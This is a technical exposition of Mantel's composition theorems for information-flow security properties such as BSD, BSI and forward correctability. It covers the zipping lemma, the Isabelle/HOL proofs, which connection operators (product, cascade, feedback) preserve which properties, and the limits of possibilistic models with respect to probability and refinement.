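| visible | visible | visible |
| don't-care | confidential | don't-care |
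| confidential | confidential | don't-care |
| confidential | confidential | confidential |

If a repair in one component changes a shared event, that event is confidential for the other component, so the other component's predicates apply to the change.

Under the two middle rows, the designer can let one component use a hidden message for repairs, or neither. Suppose A could also perform a on its own, so that its longest traces are ⟨h.a⟩, ⟨m.a⟩ and ⟨a⟩. It would then satisfy BSD even with m classified as confidential, because it could repair a trace without using m. The original B would cause no leak, since ⟨a.b⟩ is possible without h or m.

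Proper separation rules out connecting a confidential event of one component to a visible event of the other. Mantel notes that one can get around this by reclassifying the visible event as don't-care before applying the theorems, since most predicates still hold after that change. This only helps if the observer of the composite cannot see the event.

### Repairs that cross between components

The second side condition, *well-behaved composition*, requires each component to cope with the other's repairs. It has four cases, and one of them must hold:

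1. *No repairs cross.* No don't-care event of either component is shared: N₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅ and N₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅.
2. *Only repairs of component 2 cross.* N₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅, and component 1 is total in C₁ ∩ N₂ and satisfies BSIA for some ρ₁.
3. *Only repairs of component 1 cross.* N₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅, and component 2 is total in C₂ ∩ N₁ and satisfies BSIA for some ρ₂.
4. *Repairs cross both ways.* Both components meet the requirements on totality and BSIA from cases 2 and 3. Each also satisfies FCIA, with parameter sets ∇ᵢ, Δᵢ and Υᵢ within Eᵢ such that
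   - V₁ ∩ V₂ ⊆ ∇₁ ∪ ∇₂,
   - C₁ ∩ N₂ ⊆ Υ₁ and C₂ ∩ N₁ ⊆ Υ₂,
   - N₁ ∩ Δ₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅ and N₂ ∩ Δ₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅.

A and B belong to case 3, with A as component 1, so B must be total in m and satisfy BSIA. B is total in m because it never refuses m, but it fails BSIA because m blocks b. A component B″ that can do b any number of times but always refuses m has the opposite fault. It satisfies BSIA trivially, because m is never admissible, but it is not total in m. When A is composed with B″, it can never send m, so the composite can do a only after h, and observing a reveals that h has happened. B′ meets both conditions.

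The choice of ρ₂ does not matter for m, because an event that a component can never refuse is admissible everywhere. We can therefore let ρ₂ select all events.

Case 4 requires more because each component's repairs can force the other to make repairs. Suppose component 1 sends messages x to component 2, which sends messages y back, and both take part in a visible event v. Component 1 also receives the secret input h. The only restrictions are these:

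- Component 1 can do v only if the number of h's, x's and y's so far is even.
- Component 2 can do v only if the number of x's and y's so far is even.

Here x is don't-care for component 1 and confidential for component 2, while y is the reverse. Each component alone satisfies BSD and BSI, because after any change to a confidential event it can restore the right parity by sending one more message. But v can occur only when both numbers are even, so the number of h's must be even too. An observer who sees v therefore learns that the number of secret inputs so far is even.

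Inserting an h before v changes the parity in component 1, so repairing the run requires another x to restore it. This x changes the parity in component 2, which then needs another y. That y changes the parity in component 1 again, so the repair never ends.

FCIA prevents this at v. The conditions on the sets in case 4 require that, for each shared visible event, at least one component can accept the other's messages directly before that event and repair its run without sending anything back. Suppose component 1 has an internal event p that also counts towards its number. After an extra y, it can then perform p followed directly by v. FCIA holds for component 1 with ∇₁ = {v}, Υ₁ = {y} and Δ₁ = {p}. Choosing ∇₂ = ∅ makes FCIA trivially true for component 2. The composite can now perform ⟨h.p.v⟩, so v no longer reveals the parity of h.

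*Theory CompositionBase* identifies the two side conditions with definitions in Mantel's 2003 thesis. The second condition was stricter in his 2002 paper, which required BSI where the thesis requires BSIA and totality in certain events, and FCI where the thesis requires FCIA. BSI requires totality in *all* confidential events, whereas the thesis requires it only in those that the other component may use for repairs. For example, if B′ has an additional confidential event k that can happen at most once and affects nothing else, it fails BSI because it refuses a second k, so the 2002 conditions exclude it. B′ still meets the 2003 conditions because A's repairs never involve k.

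### Closing the zipper

Johnson and Thayer introduced a zipping lemma in 1988 to prove that forward correctability survives composition. Mantel found that the idea works far more generally, and he derives all his composition results from a generalized version.

The run τ of the composite is already assembled. Its continuations t₁ in component 1 and t₂ in component 2 still have to be merged. A sequence λ of visible events specifies what the observer should see during the rest of the run.

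**Generalized zipping lemma.** Assume both side conditions. Let τ be a sequence over E₁ ∪ E₂, λ a sequence over V, and t₁ and t₂ sequences over E₁ and E₂, such that

(τ↾E₁).t₁ ∈ Tr₁ and (τ↾E₂).t₂ ∈ Tr₂
t₁↾V = λ↾E₁ and t₂↾V = λ↾E₂
t₁↾C₁ = ⟨⟩ and t₂↾C₂ = ⟨⟩

Then there is a sequence t with τ.t ∈ Tr, t↾V = λ and t↾C = ⟨⟩.

The traces t₁ and t₂ agree on the shared visible events, but each may contain hidden messages that the other lacks. The lemma guarantees that they can still be merged into a single trace of the composed system without changing the observation or adding a confidential event.

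In case 1 there are no such messages, so interleaving t₁ and t₂ is enough. In cases 2 and 3, the component that receives the messages can insert all of them, since its own repairs do not affect the other component. Case 4 needs an induction on the length of λ that builds the joint run from left to right.

If λ is empty, t can be empty too. Sets of traces are prefix-closed, so we can drop t₁ and t₂. Otherwise, let v be the first event of λ.

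*Suppose v belongs only to component 1.* Let t₁ = r₁.v.s₁, where r₁ contains no visible events. It contains no confidential events either, so it consists of don't-care events of component 1. The events in r₁ that component 2 shares are confidential for component 2, and BSIA and totality let us insert them into its run directly after τ. The insertions may require repairs, which turn t₂ into some t₂′ with the same visible events. The closed part of the zipper is now τ.r₁.v, and the open sides are s₁ and t₂′. One fewer visible event remains, so the induction hypothesis applies. Any new messages from component 2 are in t₂′ and can occur after v.

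*Suppose both components take part in v.* As before, inserting the shared events of r₁ into the run of component 2 gives t₂′ = r₂.v.s₂. The repairs may have put new messages into r₂. Component 2 sends these before v, so they must also enter the run of component 1 before v. If v is in ∇₁, FCIA allows one to insert them one after another, each directly before v. The insertions may need repairs from Δ₁ before v, but component 2 shares none of those events. So component 1 now performs r₁, then some sequence q with the same shared events as r₂, and then v. Interleaving q and r₂ gives a joint sequence u, and the closed part becomes τ.r₁.u.v. The induction hypothesis covers the rest.

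If v belongs only to component 2, or is in ∇₂ instead of ∇₁, the same argument works with the components exchanged.

For A and B, take τ = ⟨⟩, λ = ⟨a.b⟩, t₁ = ⟨m.a⟩ and t₂ = ⟨b⟩. The first visible event is a, and A sends m before it, so we have to insert m before b in t₂. This works with B′ and gives ⟨m.a.b⟩, but it fails with the original B because ⟨m.b⟩ is not a trace of B.

### From the lemma to the composition theorems

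By the theorem for BSD, the composite satisfies BSD if both components do and the side conditions hold. The proof starts with a run β.c.α of the composite, where c is confidential and α contains no confidential events. The projections of α may still contain events that are confidential for only one component, as m is for B. BSD is therefore applied in each component to delete all of that component's confidential events after β, starting with the last. This also deletes c. The remaining sequences t₁ and t₂ contain no confidential events, so the lemma with τ = β and λ = α↾V gives a possible run β.α′ with α′ ≈ α.

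This also explains why the side conditions mention only insertion predicates, a fact Mantel finds interesting. The deletions have already removed every hidden message that a component could have received after β, so one only has to insert those that the repaired run needs.

The proof for BSI follows the same plan but inserts c into the cleaned runs before it zips them together, so it also needs BSD. The system with the events h₁, h₂ and l, in which l can occur only if the first event was h₂, shows that BSD cannot simply be dropped from the theorem. When h₁ and h₂ are both confidential, this system satisfies BSI but not BSD. Suppose it is connected to a component that only sends h₂, any number of times, and that h₂ is classified as don't-care for this sender and for the composite. All the side conditions hold, and the sender satisfies BSI trivially because it has no confidential events. But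 the composite fails BSI, just as the system itself does once h₂ is don't-care.

The table gives the conditions for each predicate, in addition to the two side conditions. It uses two abbreviations, in which i is 1 or 2:

- (ρ) means ρᵢ(Vᵢ, Nᵢ, Cᵢ) ⊆ ρ(V, N, C) ∩ Eᵢ.
- (Γ) means ∇ ∩ Eᵢ ⊆ ∇ᵢ, Υ ∩ Eᵢ ⊆ Υᵢ and Nᵢ ∩ Δᵢ ⊆ Δ.

| To get this for the composite from the components | both components must also satisfy | and the parameters and views must satisfy |
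|---|---|---|
| R | | |
| BSD | | |
| BSI | BSD | |
| BSIA | BSD | (ρ) |
| FCD | BSD | (Γ), N₁ ∩ Δ₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅, N₂ ∩ Δ₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅ |
| FCI | BSD, BSIA, totality in Cᵢ ∩ Υᵢ | (Γ), one-way repairs |
| FCIA | BSD, BSIA, totality in Cᵢ ∩ Υᵢ ∩ Nⱼ ∩ Δⱼ, where j is the other component | (ρ), (Γ), one-way repairs |
| SR, SD | | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ |
| SI | SD | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ |
| SIA | SD | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ, (ρ) |
| D, I, IA | no theorem | |

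"One-way repairs" means that N₁ ∩ Δ₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅ and N₂ ∩ Δ₂ ∩ E₁ ⊆ Υ₁, or the same with 1 and 2 exchanged.

R and BSD do not always survive composition, even though their cells are empty. Except in case 1, the side conditions already require BSIA or more from at least one component, which is why A and B could both satisfy BSD and still leak when composed.

Condition (ρ) ensures that admissibility in the composite implies admissibility in its components. Suppose c is admissible in the composite after β. Then some run γ.c is possible, where γ agrees with β on the events in ρ(V, N, C). The projections of β and γ to component i therefore agree on the events in ρ(V, N, C) ∩ Eᵢ. If ρᵢ selected events outside this set, c might be admissible in the composite but not in the component, and BSIA for the component would not justify inserting c.

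The conditions on ∇ and Υ in (Γ) ensure that the components' predicates cover every pair of events that the composite's predicate covers. The condition on Δ ensures that the composite's predicate permits the repairs that the components make.

FCI needs BSIA and totality because c and v may belong to different components. FCI for component 2 covers only the insertion of c directly before a visible event of component 2. If v belongs only to component 1, component 2 must therefore be able to accept c wherever it occurs. In the theorem for FCIA, the admissibility of c is already a premise, so totality is needed only for events that the other component may insert as repairs before v.

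For FCD, neither component may use a shared event for repairs before v, because FCD covers deletions and does not guarantee that the other component can accept an additional message there. The theorem for FCI allows such messages in one direction, because FCI covers insertions before v.

### Strict predicates share no don't-care events

The strict predicates, which allow no repairs, require less of the components than the non-strict ones, but their composition theorems restrict the views. The library of Bračevac and colleagues adds the assumption that N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ, so a component's event is don't-care for that component exactly when it is don't-care for the composite.

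A shared event that is don't-care for the composite would then be don't-care for both components, which proper separation forbids. So the composite has no shared don't-care events, and the composition always falls under case 1. A and B could not meet this assumption, since m is don't-care for the composite but not for B.

Grewe and colleagues' list of theorems omits this assumption, but a counterexample for SD shows that it is necessary. Suppose a component's longest trace is ⟨c.k⟩ and both events are confidential for it. Deleting k leaves ⟨c⟩, and deleting c from that leaves the empty trace, so SD holds. Let the other component do nothing, and let k be a don't-care event for the composite. Now c is the last confidential event in ⟨c.k⟩, and deleting it leaves ⟨k⟩, which is not a possible trace. The composite therefore fails SD, although both components satisfy it and both side conditions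 hold.

### Why free repairs are difficult

D, I and IA allow a repair before the perturbation, and such a repair reopens the closed part of the zipper. Both components have already performed τ together, and if the repair changes one component's earlier events, they may no longer match the other's.

This can happen even when the side conditions hold. Suppose component 1 is the earlier system that satisfies D but not BSD, with n replaced by a message m to component 2. Its traces are then the prefixes of ⟨v.h.l⟩ and ⟨m.v.l⟩. Component 2 has no visible events. It can receive m at any time, but it can perform its own confidential event k only as its first event.

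Component 2 satisfies BSD, and hence D. It is also total in m and satisfies BSIA with all events in ρ₂, so the composition falls under case 3. The run ⟨v.k.h.l⟩ is possible. To delete h from it, component 1 has to insert m before v. But D requires the other visible and confidential events to stay in the same order, so k must still come after v. Component 2 would then have to perform k after receiving m, which it can't do. D therefore fails for the composite.

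BSD avoids this problem because it leaves everything before the deleted event unchanged. R allows free repairs but still has a composition theorem because it deletes *all* confidential events. One can therefore apply the lemma with an empty τ and rebuild the whole run from the start, without keeping any confidential event in its place.

D survives composition if the components share no don't-care events and each classifies its events exactly as the composite does. Each repair then stays inside one component, and the repaired runs are easy to interleave. But a designer then has little reason to choose D for its tolerance of shared repairs, and the kit provides no separate theorem for this case.

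### The machine-checked proofs

Until 2018, the unwinding and composition theorems had only pen-and-paper proofs, and Mantel's 2002 paper only sketches the proof of the zipping lemma. Grewe and colleagues then re-proved all fourteen unwinding theorems and all eleven composition theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They found one technical mistake, an incorrect step in the proof of the generalized zipping lemma. The lemma was correct, and they repaired the step.

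A mistake in this proof isn't surprising, because it has to keep track of two runs, their shared events and the repairs in each. *Theory GeneralizedZippingLemma* proves the four cases of well-behaved composition separately, then combines them into the full lemma. The printed proof takes up 78 pages, compared with 12 for all fourteen unwinding theorems. The composition theorems depend on this lemma, so an error in its statement could have invalidated all of them.

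To use the library, the user supplies two event systems and three views, then proves that the systems are composable, the views are valid and the two side conditions hold. Most of the composition theorems can then be applied to these systems. The theorems for strict predicates also require a proof that N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ. Isabelle enforces this condition, but someone working from the printed list would not know about it.

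## Which properties survive product, cascade and feedback

Since McCullough's 1987 counterexample to generalized noninterference, researchers have asked which connections preserve each new security property. With the theorems about single predicates, one can answer this by looking up the predicates and the view that make up the property, then checking the side conditions for the kind of connection involved.

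Assume that both components place each shared event on the same level, high or low. Shared low-level events are then visible for both, so no repair ever changes them. The status of shared high-level events depends on the view:

- Under the all-high view, they are confidential for both components.
- Under the high-input view, they are don't-care for the sender and confidential for the receiver.

Proper separation of views holds in both cases, so only well-behaved composition is left to check. In the table, "yes" means that the composed system has the property whenever both components do. The cascade column includes relaxed cascades, and the feedback column covers every possible connection.

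| Property | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference | yes | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | yes |
| Perfect security property | yes | yes | yes |
| Nondeducibility on outputs | yes | if no low-level user input is connected | if no low-level user input is connected |
| Generalized noninference | yes | no | no |
| Interleaving-based generalized noninterference | yes | yes | no |
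| Generalized noninterference | yes | yes | no |
| Weakened forward correctability | yes | yes | yes |
| Forward correctability | yes | yes | yes |

Mantel derives most of the positive entries from his zipping lemma. He sorts them into three classes, depending on whether repairs stay within one component, pass between components in only one direction, or pass in both directions.

### Repairs that stay inside a component

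Under the all-high view there are no don't-care events, so no repair can involve a shared event, and the first case of well-behaved composition holds for every connection. The theorem for R then covers noninference, even with feedback. Separability and the perfect security property consist of BSD and BSIA. The theorem for BSIA also requires condition (ρ): a component's ρ may select only events that the composite's ρ also selects. For separability, ρ selects a system's high-level events, and a component's high-level events are also high-level in the composite. For the perfect security property, ρ selects all of a system's events. Both properties therefore survive every connection.

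Nondeducibility on outputs is almost as robust, but its ρ includes the low-level user inputs, and connecting such an input to another component makes it an internal event of the composite. Suppose the service whose confidential log never has more entries than there have been user requests is connected to a front end that sends the requests. Log entries still depend only on requests, but requests no longer count as user inputs. A log entry therefore counts as admissible at the start, where it cannot occur, and nondeducibility on outputs fails. The perfect security property still holds, so the failure seems to come from the definition rather than the system.

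A product has no shared events, so it belongs to the same class whatever the view. Generalized noninference, generalized noninterference and forward correctability therefore survive products, although they treat some high-level events as don't-care. The theorems for BSI, FCD and FCI require further predicates such as BSD, but every named property that contains one of the three also contains the predicates that its theorem requires. If the two components have different properties, the product has every property that follows from each of them and survives products. For example, the product of a system with noninference and a system with forward correctability satisfies generalized noninference. Mantel credits this type of result to a 1998 paper by Zakinthinos and Lee.

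The components' properties and the way they are connected can also jointly guarantee a property of the whole system. Suppose the first component of a relaxed cascade satisfies noninference and the second satisfies only generalized noninference. The first has no don't-care events. The second's don't-care events are high-level outputs and internal events, which are never passed back to the first. So no repair in one component affects the other, and the whole system satisfies generalized noninference.

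### Repairs that cross in one direction

Suppose that both components of a relaxed cascade satisfy generalized noninterference. Repairing a run of the first component may involve high-level messages to the second, but the second sends nothing to the first, so N₂ ∩ E₁ = ∅. The third case of well-behaved composition then requires component 2 to accept all these messages and to satisfy BSIA. Both follow from BSI, which is part of generalized noninterference. By the theorems for BSD and BSI, the cascade then satisfies generalized noninterference too. Zakinthinos and Lee proved this result in 1995, confirming McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback.

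Generalized noninference contains no insertion predicate, so it does not guarantee that the second component can cope with an extra message. McLean nevertheless lists it among the properties that survive a cascade with themselves. This is wrong even for a plain cascade, where everything the first component sends goes to the second:

- The traces of component 1 are the prefixes of ⟨h.x⟩ and ⟨m.x⟩.
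- The traces of component 2 are the prefixes of ⟨m.x⟩ and ⟨x.y⟩.

Here h is a high-level input, m a high-level message, x a low-level message and y a low-level output. Component 1 can replace h with m, and component 2 does not need m, so both satisfy generalized noninference. The composite can perform ⟨h.x.y⟩. Without h, component 1 has to send m before x, and component 2 cannot output y after receiving m. An observer who sees ⟨x.y⟩ therefore knows that h has happened.

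The same counterexample works in McLean's model of timed inputs and outputs. His proof takes the high-level messages from the repaired run of the first component and feeds them to the second, but generalized noninference only promises the second component a run with no high-level inputs at all. The mistake also undermines his observation that a property seems to survive a cascade with itself or with anything stronger. Mantel re-derives McLean's other results about cascades, including several with two different properties, but not this one:

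| First component | Second component | Relaxed cascade |
|---|---|---|
| noninference | generalized noninference | generalized noninference |
| generalized noninference | generalized noninterference | generalized noninference |
| generalized noninference | separability, and never refuses an input | generalized noninference |
| generalized noninterference | separability, and never refuses an input | generalized noninterference |

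The second component can have a weak property only in the first row, because there the first component never uses a message for repairs. In the other rows, the second component has to accept whatever the first component sends.

Interleaving-based generalized noninterference needs a separate argument, because the kit has no composition theorem for D or I. Suppose we interleave a possible observation of a relaxed cascade, in any way, with any sequence of high-level inputs. Component 1 has a run that fits its part of the resulting sequence. The messages it sends in that run are just more high-level inputs for component 2, so component 2 has a run that fits the sequence with those messages added. Nothing in component 2's run affects component 1, so the two runs together form a run of the whole cascade.

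D alone does not always survive a relaxed cascade. The earlier component that can perform k only as its first event gave a counterexample. D and I together do better because they let component 2 adapt to any high-level inputs at any point, whereas D alone covers only deletions.

### Repairs that cross in both directions

Feedback does not preserve generalized noninterference, because a repair can come back to the component that started it. In the earlier example, each of the two components with parity counts satisfies the property alone, but once they are connected with feedback, their repairs before the visible event v never end.

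McLean meets the same obstacle when he tries to extend his proof for cascades to feedback. For every time i, he can construct runs of the two components that fit together up to time i. But composition requires a single pair that fits together at *all* times, and having a possibly different pair for each i does not guarantee one.

Forward correctability stops the exchange at each shared low-level event. Such an event is always an input of one of the two components. FCI requires this component to accept an extra high-level input directly before the low-level one, and with Δ empty it may not do anything in between. In the notation of the fourth case of well-behaved composition, ∇ᵢ = Υᵢ = Iᵢ and Δᵢ = ∅, so that

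- V₁ ∩ V₂ ⊆ I₁ ∪ I₂, because one component always receives what the other sends,
- C₁ ∩ N₂ ⊆ I₁ and C₂ ∩ N₁ ⊆ I₂, because only inputs are confidential under the high-input view, and
- the two conditions on Δ₁ and Δ₂ hold because both sets are empty.

The other requirements for FCD and FCI are also easy to check, and forward correctability survives every connection.

### Why the effect on repairs matters more than the operator

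McLean organizes his results by operator, covering product, then cascade, then feedback. Mantel classifies them by how a restriction affects the repairs, regardless of whether the restriction comes from the connection or from the property. He groups noninference under feedback with generalized noninference under product, even though the operators differ, because in both cases no repair reaches a shared event.

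His classification is also more precise than the table at the start of this section, in which a single "no" covers every kind of feedback. For generalized noninterference, two kinds are harmless:

- *High-level messages pass in one direction only, while low-level messages pass in both.* Repairs never involve low-level messages, so this counts as one-way traffic. The receiver of secret data can send public acknowledgements, for example.
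- *High-level messages pass in both directions, but the components share no low-level events.* The fourth case then holds with ∇₁ = ∇₂ = ∅, which makes FCIA trivially true. Each visible event belongs to only one component, so the other can always postpone its reply until after that event.

Composing two components that satisfy generalized noninterference can therefore violate the property only if they exchange high-level messages in both directions *and* share a low-level event. The parity pair does both. This agrees with another result of Zakinthinos and Lee that Mantel describes. If every feedback loop with high-level events contains a delay component that holds back each reply until after the next low-level event, the composed system still satisfies generalized noninterference.

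### Weakened forward correctability

Forward correctability, written as BSD, BSI, FCD and FCI, is stronger than the composition theorems require. FCD is unnecessary because the theorems' side conditions contain only insertion predicates and BSD already covers all deletions. Forward correctability also restricts repairs before a shared visible event more than the theorems do. The theorems forbid only repairs with events that the other component shares, whereas forward correctability's empty Δ forbids internal steps as well.

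Mantel removes both excesses. A system satisfies *weakened forward correctability* if, for the high-input view, it satisfies BSD, BSI, and FCI with

∇ = I, Υ = I, Δ = E ∖ (I ∪ O)

Δ now contains all internal events, which no other component can share. The conditions of the fourth case and of the theorems for BSD, BSI and FCI still hold, so the new property also survives every connection.

For example, a server might accept high-level inputs *hi* at any time, but have to finish an internal step *p* after each one before it can accept a low-level input *li*. The server violates forward correctability because it cannot accept *li* directly after an inserted *hi*, but it satisfies weakened forward correctability, which allows the internal event *p* to occur between them.

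This server satisfies FCD, though only because *hi* never comes directly before *li*. Mantel gives another system to show that FCD can fail as well. Write hi* for any number of *hi*'s, including none, and let *ho* be a high-level output. The possible traces are all those of the forms

hi*, hi.hi*.li.hi*, ho.hi*, ho.hi*.li.hi*

So *li* can occur at most once and never first, and *ho* can occur only first. The system satisfies BSD because, although deleting *hi* from ⟨hi.li⟩ leaves the impossible trace ⟨li⟩, adding *ho* gives the possible trace ⟨ho.li⟩. It satisfies BSI because *hi* is always possible, and an inserted *hi* can take the place of *ho*. It also satisfies FCI, since *li* remains possible directly after an inserted *hi*. But it violates FCD, which requires *li* to be possible immediately after *hi* is deleted, without *ho* in front of it.

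Forward correctability is thus strictly stronger than the weakened version. This contradicts Zakinthinos and Lee's 1996 claim that forward correctability is the weakest composable property among those that only rule out conditions on low-level inputs. Mantel's property seems to be of the same kind, because the only visible events in its ∇ are low-level inputs. He adds that the theorem behind their claim relies on notions they never define, such as a condition "becoming false". His counterexample refutes the claim as one would naturally read it, and without definitions one cannot defend a stricter reading.

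Setting ∇ = O also meets the side conditions, because every shared event is an output of one component and an input of the other. Like weakened forward correctability, the resulting property survives every connection, but it restricts repairs before low-level outputs instead of low-level inputs, and neither property implies the other. The milder side conditions in Mantel's 2003 thesis do not yield a weaker property here. They require a component to be total only in the messages that the other component uses for repairs, but if a property is to survive *every* connection, any high-level input might be such a message.

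Mantel concludes that his property makes forward correctability obsolete, just as forward correctability had made restrictiveness obsolete. This seems right for someone who only wants a composable property. Mantel's weaker property also takes less work to prove by unwinding, because it needs only osc, lrf, lrb and fcrb, while forward correctability also needs fcrf and a stricter form of fcrb. Forward correctability may still be worth having if the low-level user can notice a delay, since the server with the step p takes longer to accept *li* after a secret input.

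### Components that need no proof

Some components satisfy most predicates simply because they lack one class of events:

| The component has | It satisfies |
|---|---|
| no confidential events | all fourteen predicates |
| no visible events | R, D, BSD, FCD, FCI and FCIA |
| no visible events, and is total in C | also I and BSI |
| no visible events, and ρ contains C ∪ N | also IA and BSIA |

The first row holds because there is nothing to delete or insert. For BSD in the second row, one can cut the run off at the point of the deletion. This leaves a prefix of a possible trace, with no later observation to preserve. The strict predicates are missing from the last three rows because they do not allow repairs, and cutting a run off is a repair. For example, if the longest trace is ⟨h.n⟩, with h confidential and n don't-care, SD fails because n cannot occur without h. Grewe and colleagues include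 lemmas of this kind in the Isabelle version of the kit.

Mantel applies this to untrusted programs, which may contain a Trojan horse. One can connect such a program to the high-level side of a security-critical system without analysing its code if the program cannot take part in any event the low-level observer sees. The program then satisfies noninference, separability, nondeducibility on outputs, the perfect security property and generalized noninference. If it also never refuses an input, it satisfies generalized noninterference and forward correctability as well.

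The critical system still needs a proof, and the property to prove depends on the program. If the program never refuses an input, the critical system only needs to satisfy generalized noninterference, even with messages in both directions, because the two share no low-level events. An input queue that accepts everything would ensure that the program never refuses an input. If the program may refuse inputs, generalized noninterference is not enough, and the critical system should satisfy a property that never relies on messages for repairs, such as noninference or the perfect security property.

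### A ring of three components

The facts about trivial predicates have a less obvious use. Mantel connects three components in a ring, and each sends high-level messages to the next:

| Component | Secret input from outside | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ | h₁₃ | h₁₂ |
| 2 | h₂ | h₁₂ | h₂₃ |
| 3 | h₃ | h₂₃ | h₁₃ |

Each component also has a low-level event of its own (l₁, l₂ or l₃), and each pair shares one (l₁₂, l₁₃ or l₂₃). For each component, the messages it sends are don't-care events, and its other high-level events are confidential. Suppose each component satisfies BSD and BSI.

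Between any two components, repairs cross in only one direction. Components 1 and 2 can therefore be combined under the third case, and the pair satisfies BSD and BSI. But when we connect component 3 to this pair, repairs cross in both directions, because the pair can send h₂₃ to component 3, which can send h₁₃ back. The pair and component 3 also share the low-level events l₁₃ and l₂₃. That leaves only the fourth case, which requires a forward-correctable predicate that nobody has proved for any of the components.

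The pair satisfies the predicate anyway. Insert the message h₁₃ directly before one of the two shared low-level events:

- *Before l₁₃.* Component 1 takes part in this event, so it may have to send h₁₂ first to repair its run. Component 2 does not take part in l₁₃. It can accept h₁₂ and leave its own repairs, including any h₂₃, until afterwards.
- *Before l₂₃.* Component 1 receives h₁₃ but does not take part in l₂₃, so it can leave all its repairs until afterwards.

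In both cases the pair sends nothing to component 3 before the visible event, so the pair satisfies FCI with ∇ = {l₁₃, l₂₃}, Υ = {h₁₃} and Δ = {h₁₂}. This ∇ contains every visible event that the pair shares with component 3, so we can choose ∇₃ = ∅, which makes FCI trivially true for component 3. The fourth case therefore holds, and the ring satisfies BSD and BSI.

Mantel calls such a property *emergent*. Each component trivially satisfies FCI for suitable parameters, and the composition theorems combine these trivial results into a nontrivial one. He proves by induction that this extends to any number of components that each satisfy BSD and BSI, if repairs between any two components cross in at most one direction and no event belongs to more than two components.

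*How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) proves a special case. A system of components with generalized noninterference can fail to have it only where two components are in direct feedback with each other. The property therefore survives if every feedback path contains at least three components. Mantel calls this result astonishing, but it is less surprising given that a low-level event involves at most two components, so a ring of three always has one that can wait until the event is over.

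Adding a relay to the channel from component 2 back to component 1 repairs the parity pair in this way. The relay accepts each y and later passes it on as a new message z, which component 1 counts instead of y. After an extra h, component 1 sends x and component 2 sends y. Both then have even counts while the relay still holds the message. The run ⟨h.x.y.v⟩ is now possible, so v no longer reveals whether the number of secret inputs is even.

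This works only because the relay may hold a message for any length of time. If v could not happen until the relay was empty, the relay would have to take part in v. Three components would then share one event, which the theorem excludes.

### Where to spend the effort

Mantel recommends designing a system so that few components handle both confidential and visible events, because only those need a proof. Suppose a gateway connects a program that works with secret keys to a public display. The key program has no visible events, and the display receives only low-level messages. If the key program never refuses an input and the gateway satisfies generalized noninterference, the whole system satisfies it too, and the other two components need no information-flow proof. Access control must ensure that the key program has no other way to reach the observer.

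Whether a component is critical depends on its own view as well as the view of the whole system. If the gateway also sent the display hidden messages to control its refresh rate, these would be don't-care events for the gateway and the system, but confidential events for the display. The display would then need a proof too, even though it never handles a key.

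## What the trace model leaves out, and what has been added

A gateway can satisfy every predicate in Mantel's kit and still pass on almost every secret it handles. The predicates depend only on which runs are possible, so they don't account for how likely a run is or how long it takes. They also provide no way to release part of a secret while protecting the rest. Critics have objected to each omission, and most objections have led to an extension.

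### Probability

Suppose a system stores one secret bit. The confidential events h₀ and h₁ set the bit to 0 or 1, and the visible events l₀ and l₁ report it. Each report is correct with probability 0.99. Since a wrong report is always possible, every sequence of these four events is a possible trace. All fourteen predicates hold, because any change to a possible trace gives another possible trace.

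But a single report reveals nearly the whole bit. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. After the report, one value has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, so the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

The report has therefore leaked about 0.92 bits. If the system reports the same bit three times with independent errors, the majority value is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

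A system that ignores the bit and reports at random has the same traces, so no condition on traces alone can distinguish the two systems. The best defence of the model is that it finds some leaks without needing any probabilities. If an observation is possible with one secret and impossible with another, its probability differs between the two. A designer can check for such leaks before knowing how a scheduler or a network will resolve the open choices. A possibilistic proof is therefore a sensible first step, but it is a weak guarantee for a system that makes random choices on purpose.

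For such systems, *Computational Probabilistic Non-interference* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2002) defines a probabilistic version of noninterference. The definition includes a computational case for systems that use real cryptography, where the guarantee can fail if someone breaks the cipher, but only with negligible probability.

### Refinement

A secure specification can have a leaky implementation, as with Clarkson and Schneider's secret bit. A smaller example needs only a confidential event h and a visible event l:

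- Before: ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l⟩, ⟨l.h⟩
- After: ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩

The original system satisfies the perfect security property. In the refined system, anyone who sees l knows that h has happened.

Mantel proposed a remedy in 2001 that reuses the unwinding proof of the original system. He treats refinement as the removal of transitions, so a designer refines a system by disabling certain events in certain states. Suppose there are no don't-care events and the proof of the perfect security property uses an equivalence between states. Two rules then preserve the proof:

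- The designer may disable a confidential event in any state. The unwinding conditions only restrict the confidential transitions that exist, so removing one creates no new obligation.
- If the designer disables a visible event in one state, she must disable it in every equivalent state, because equivalent states have to match each other's visible steps.

In the example, the initial state and the state after h are equivalent. The designer can disable l in both states or in neither, but she cannot allow l only after h.

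Disabling exactly the events that a designer asks to disable may break the second rule, so Mantel defines two refinement operators, one that disables more than requested and one that disables less. In his example, the visible events l₁ and l₂ and the confidential event h can each occur at most once, in any order, and the designer wants l₂ to occur only after l₁ or h. Implementing this exactly would be insecure, because an observer who sees l₂ without l₁ before it learns that h has occurred. The stricter operator also disables l₂ after h, so l₂ can occur only after l₁. The more lenient operator leaves l₂ possible from the start. Both results satisfy the perfect security property, but only the stricter one enforces the order that the designer wanted.

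Mantel proves that these operators are optimal for a single refinement step, under some assumptions about the request, if the designer starts with the smallest suitable equivalence. With a larger equivalence, the designer would disable an event in more states than necessary. After one refinement the equivalence may no longer be the smallest, and Mantel leaves open how to find the smallest one efficiently in practice.

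Two complications arise in larger systems. A change that is safe for one observer may create a leak for another, so Mantel combines the equivalences of all observers who can see the disabled event. With don't-care events, a state may match a visible step with a longer sequence that includes hidden steps. The operator must then account for the hidden steps the proof relied on, because removing one can invalidate the match. Mantel gives such operators for BSD and BSIA.

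Whether confidential events can be disabled also depends on the property. BSI requires every confidential event to be possible at all times, so disabling one violates BSI. Disabling an input likewise violates forward correctability, and Mantel's operator for that property never disables one.

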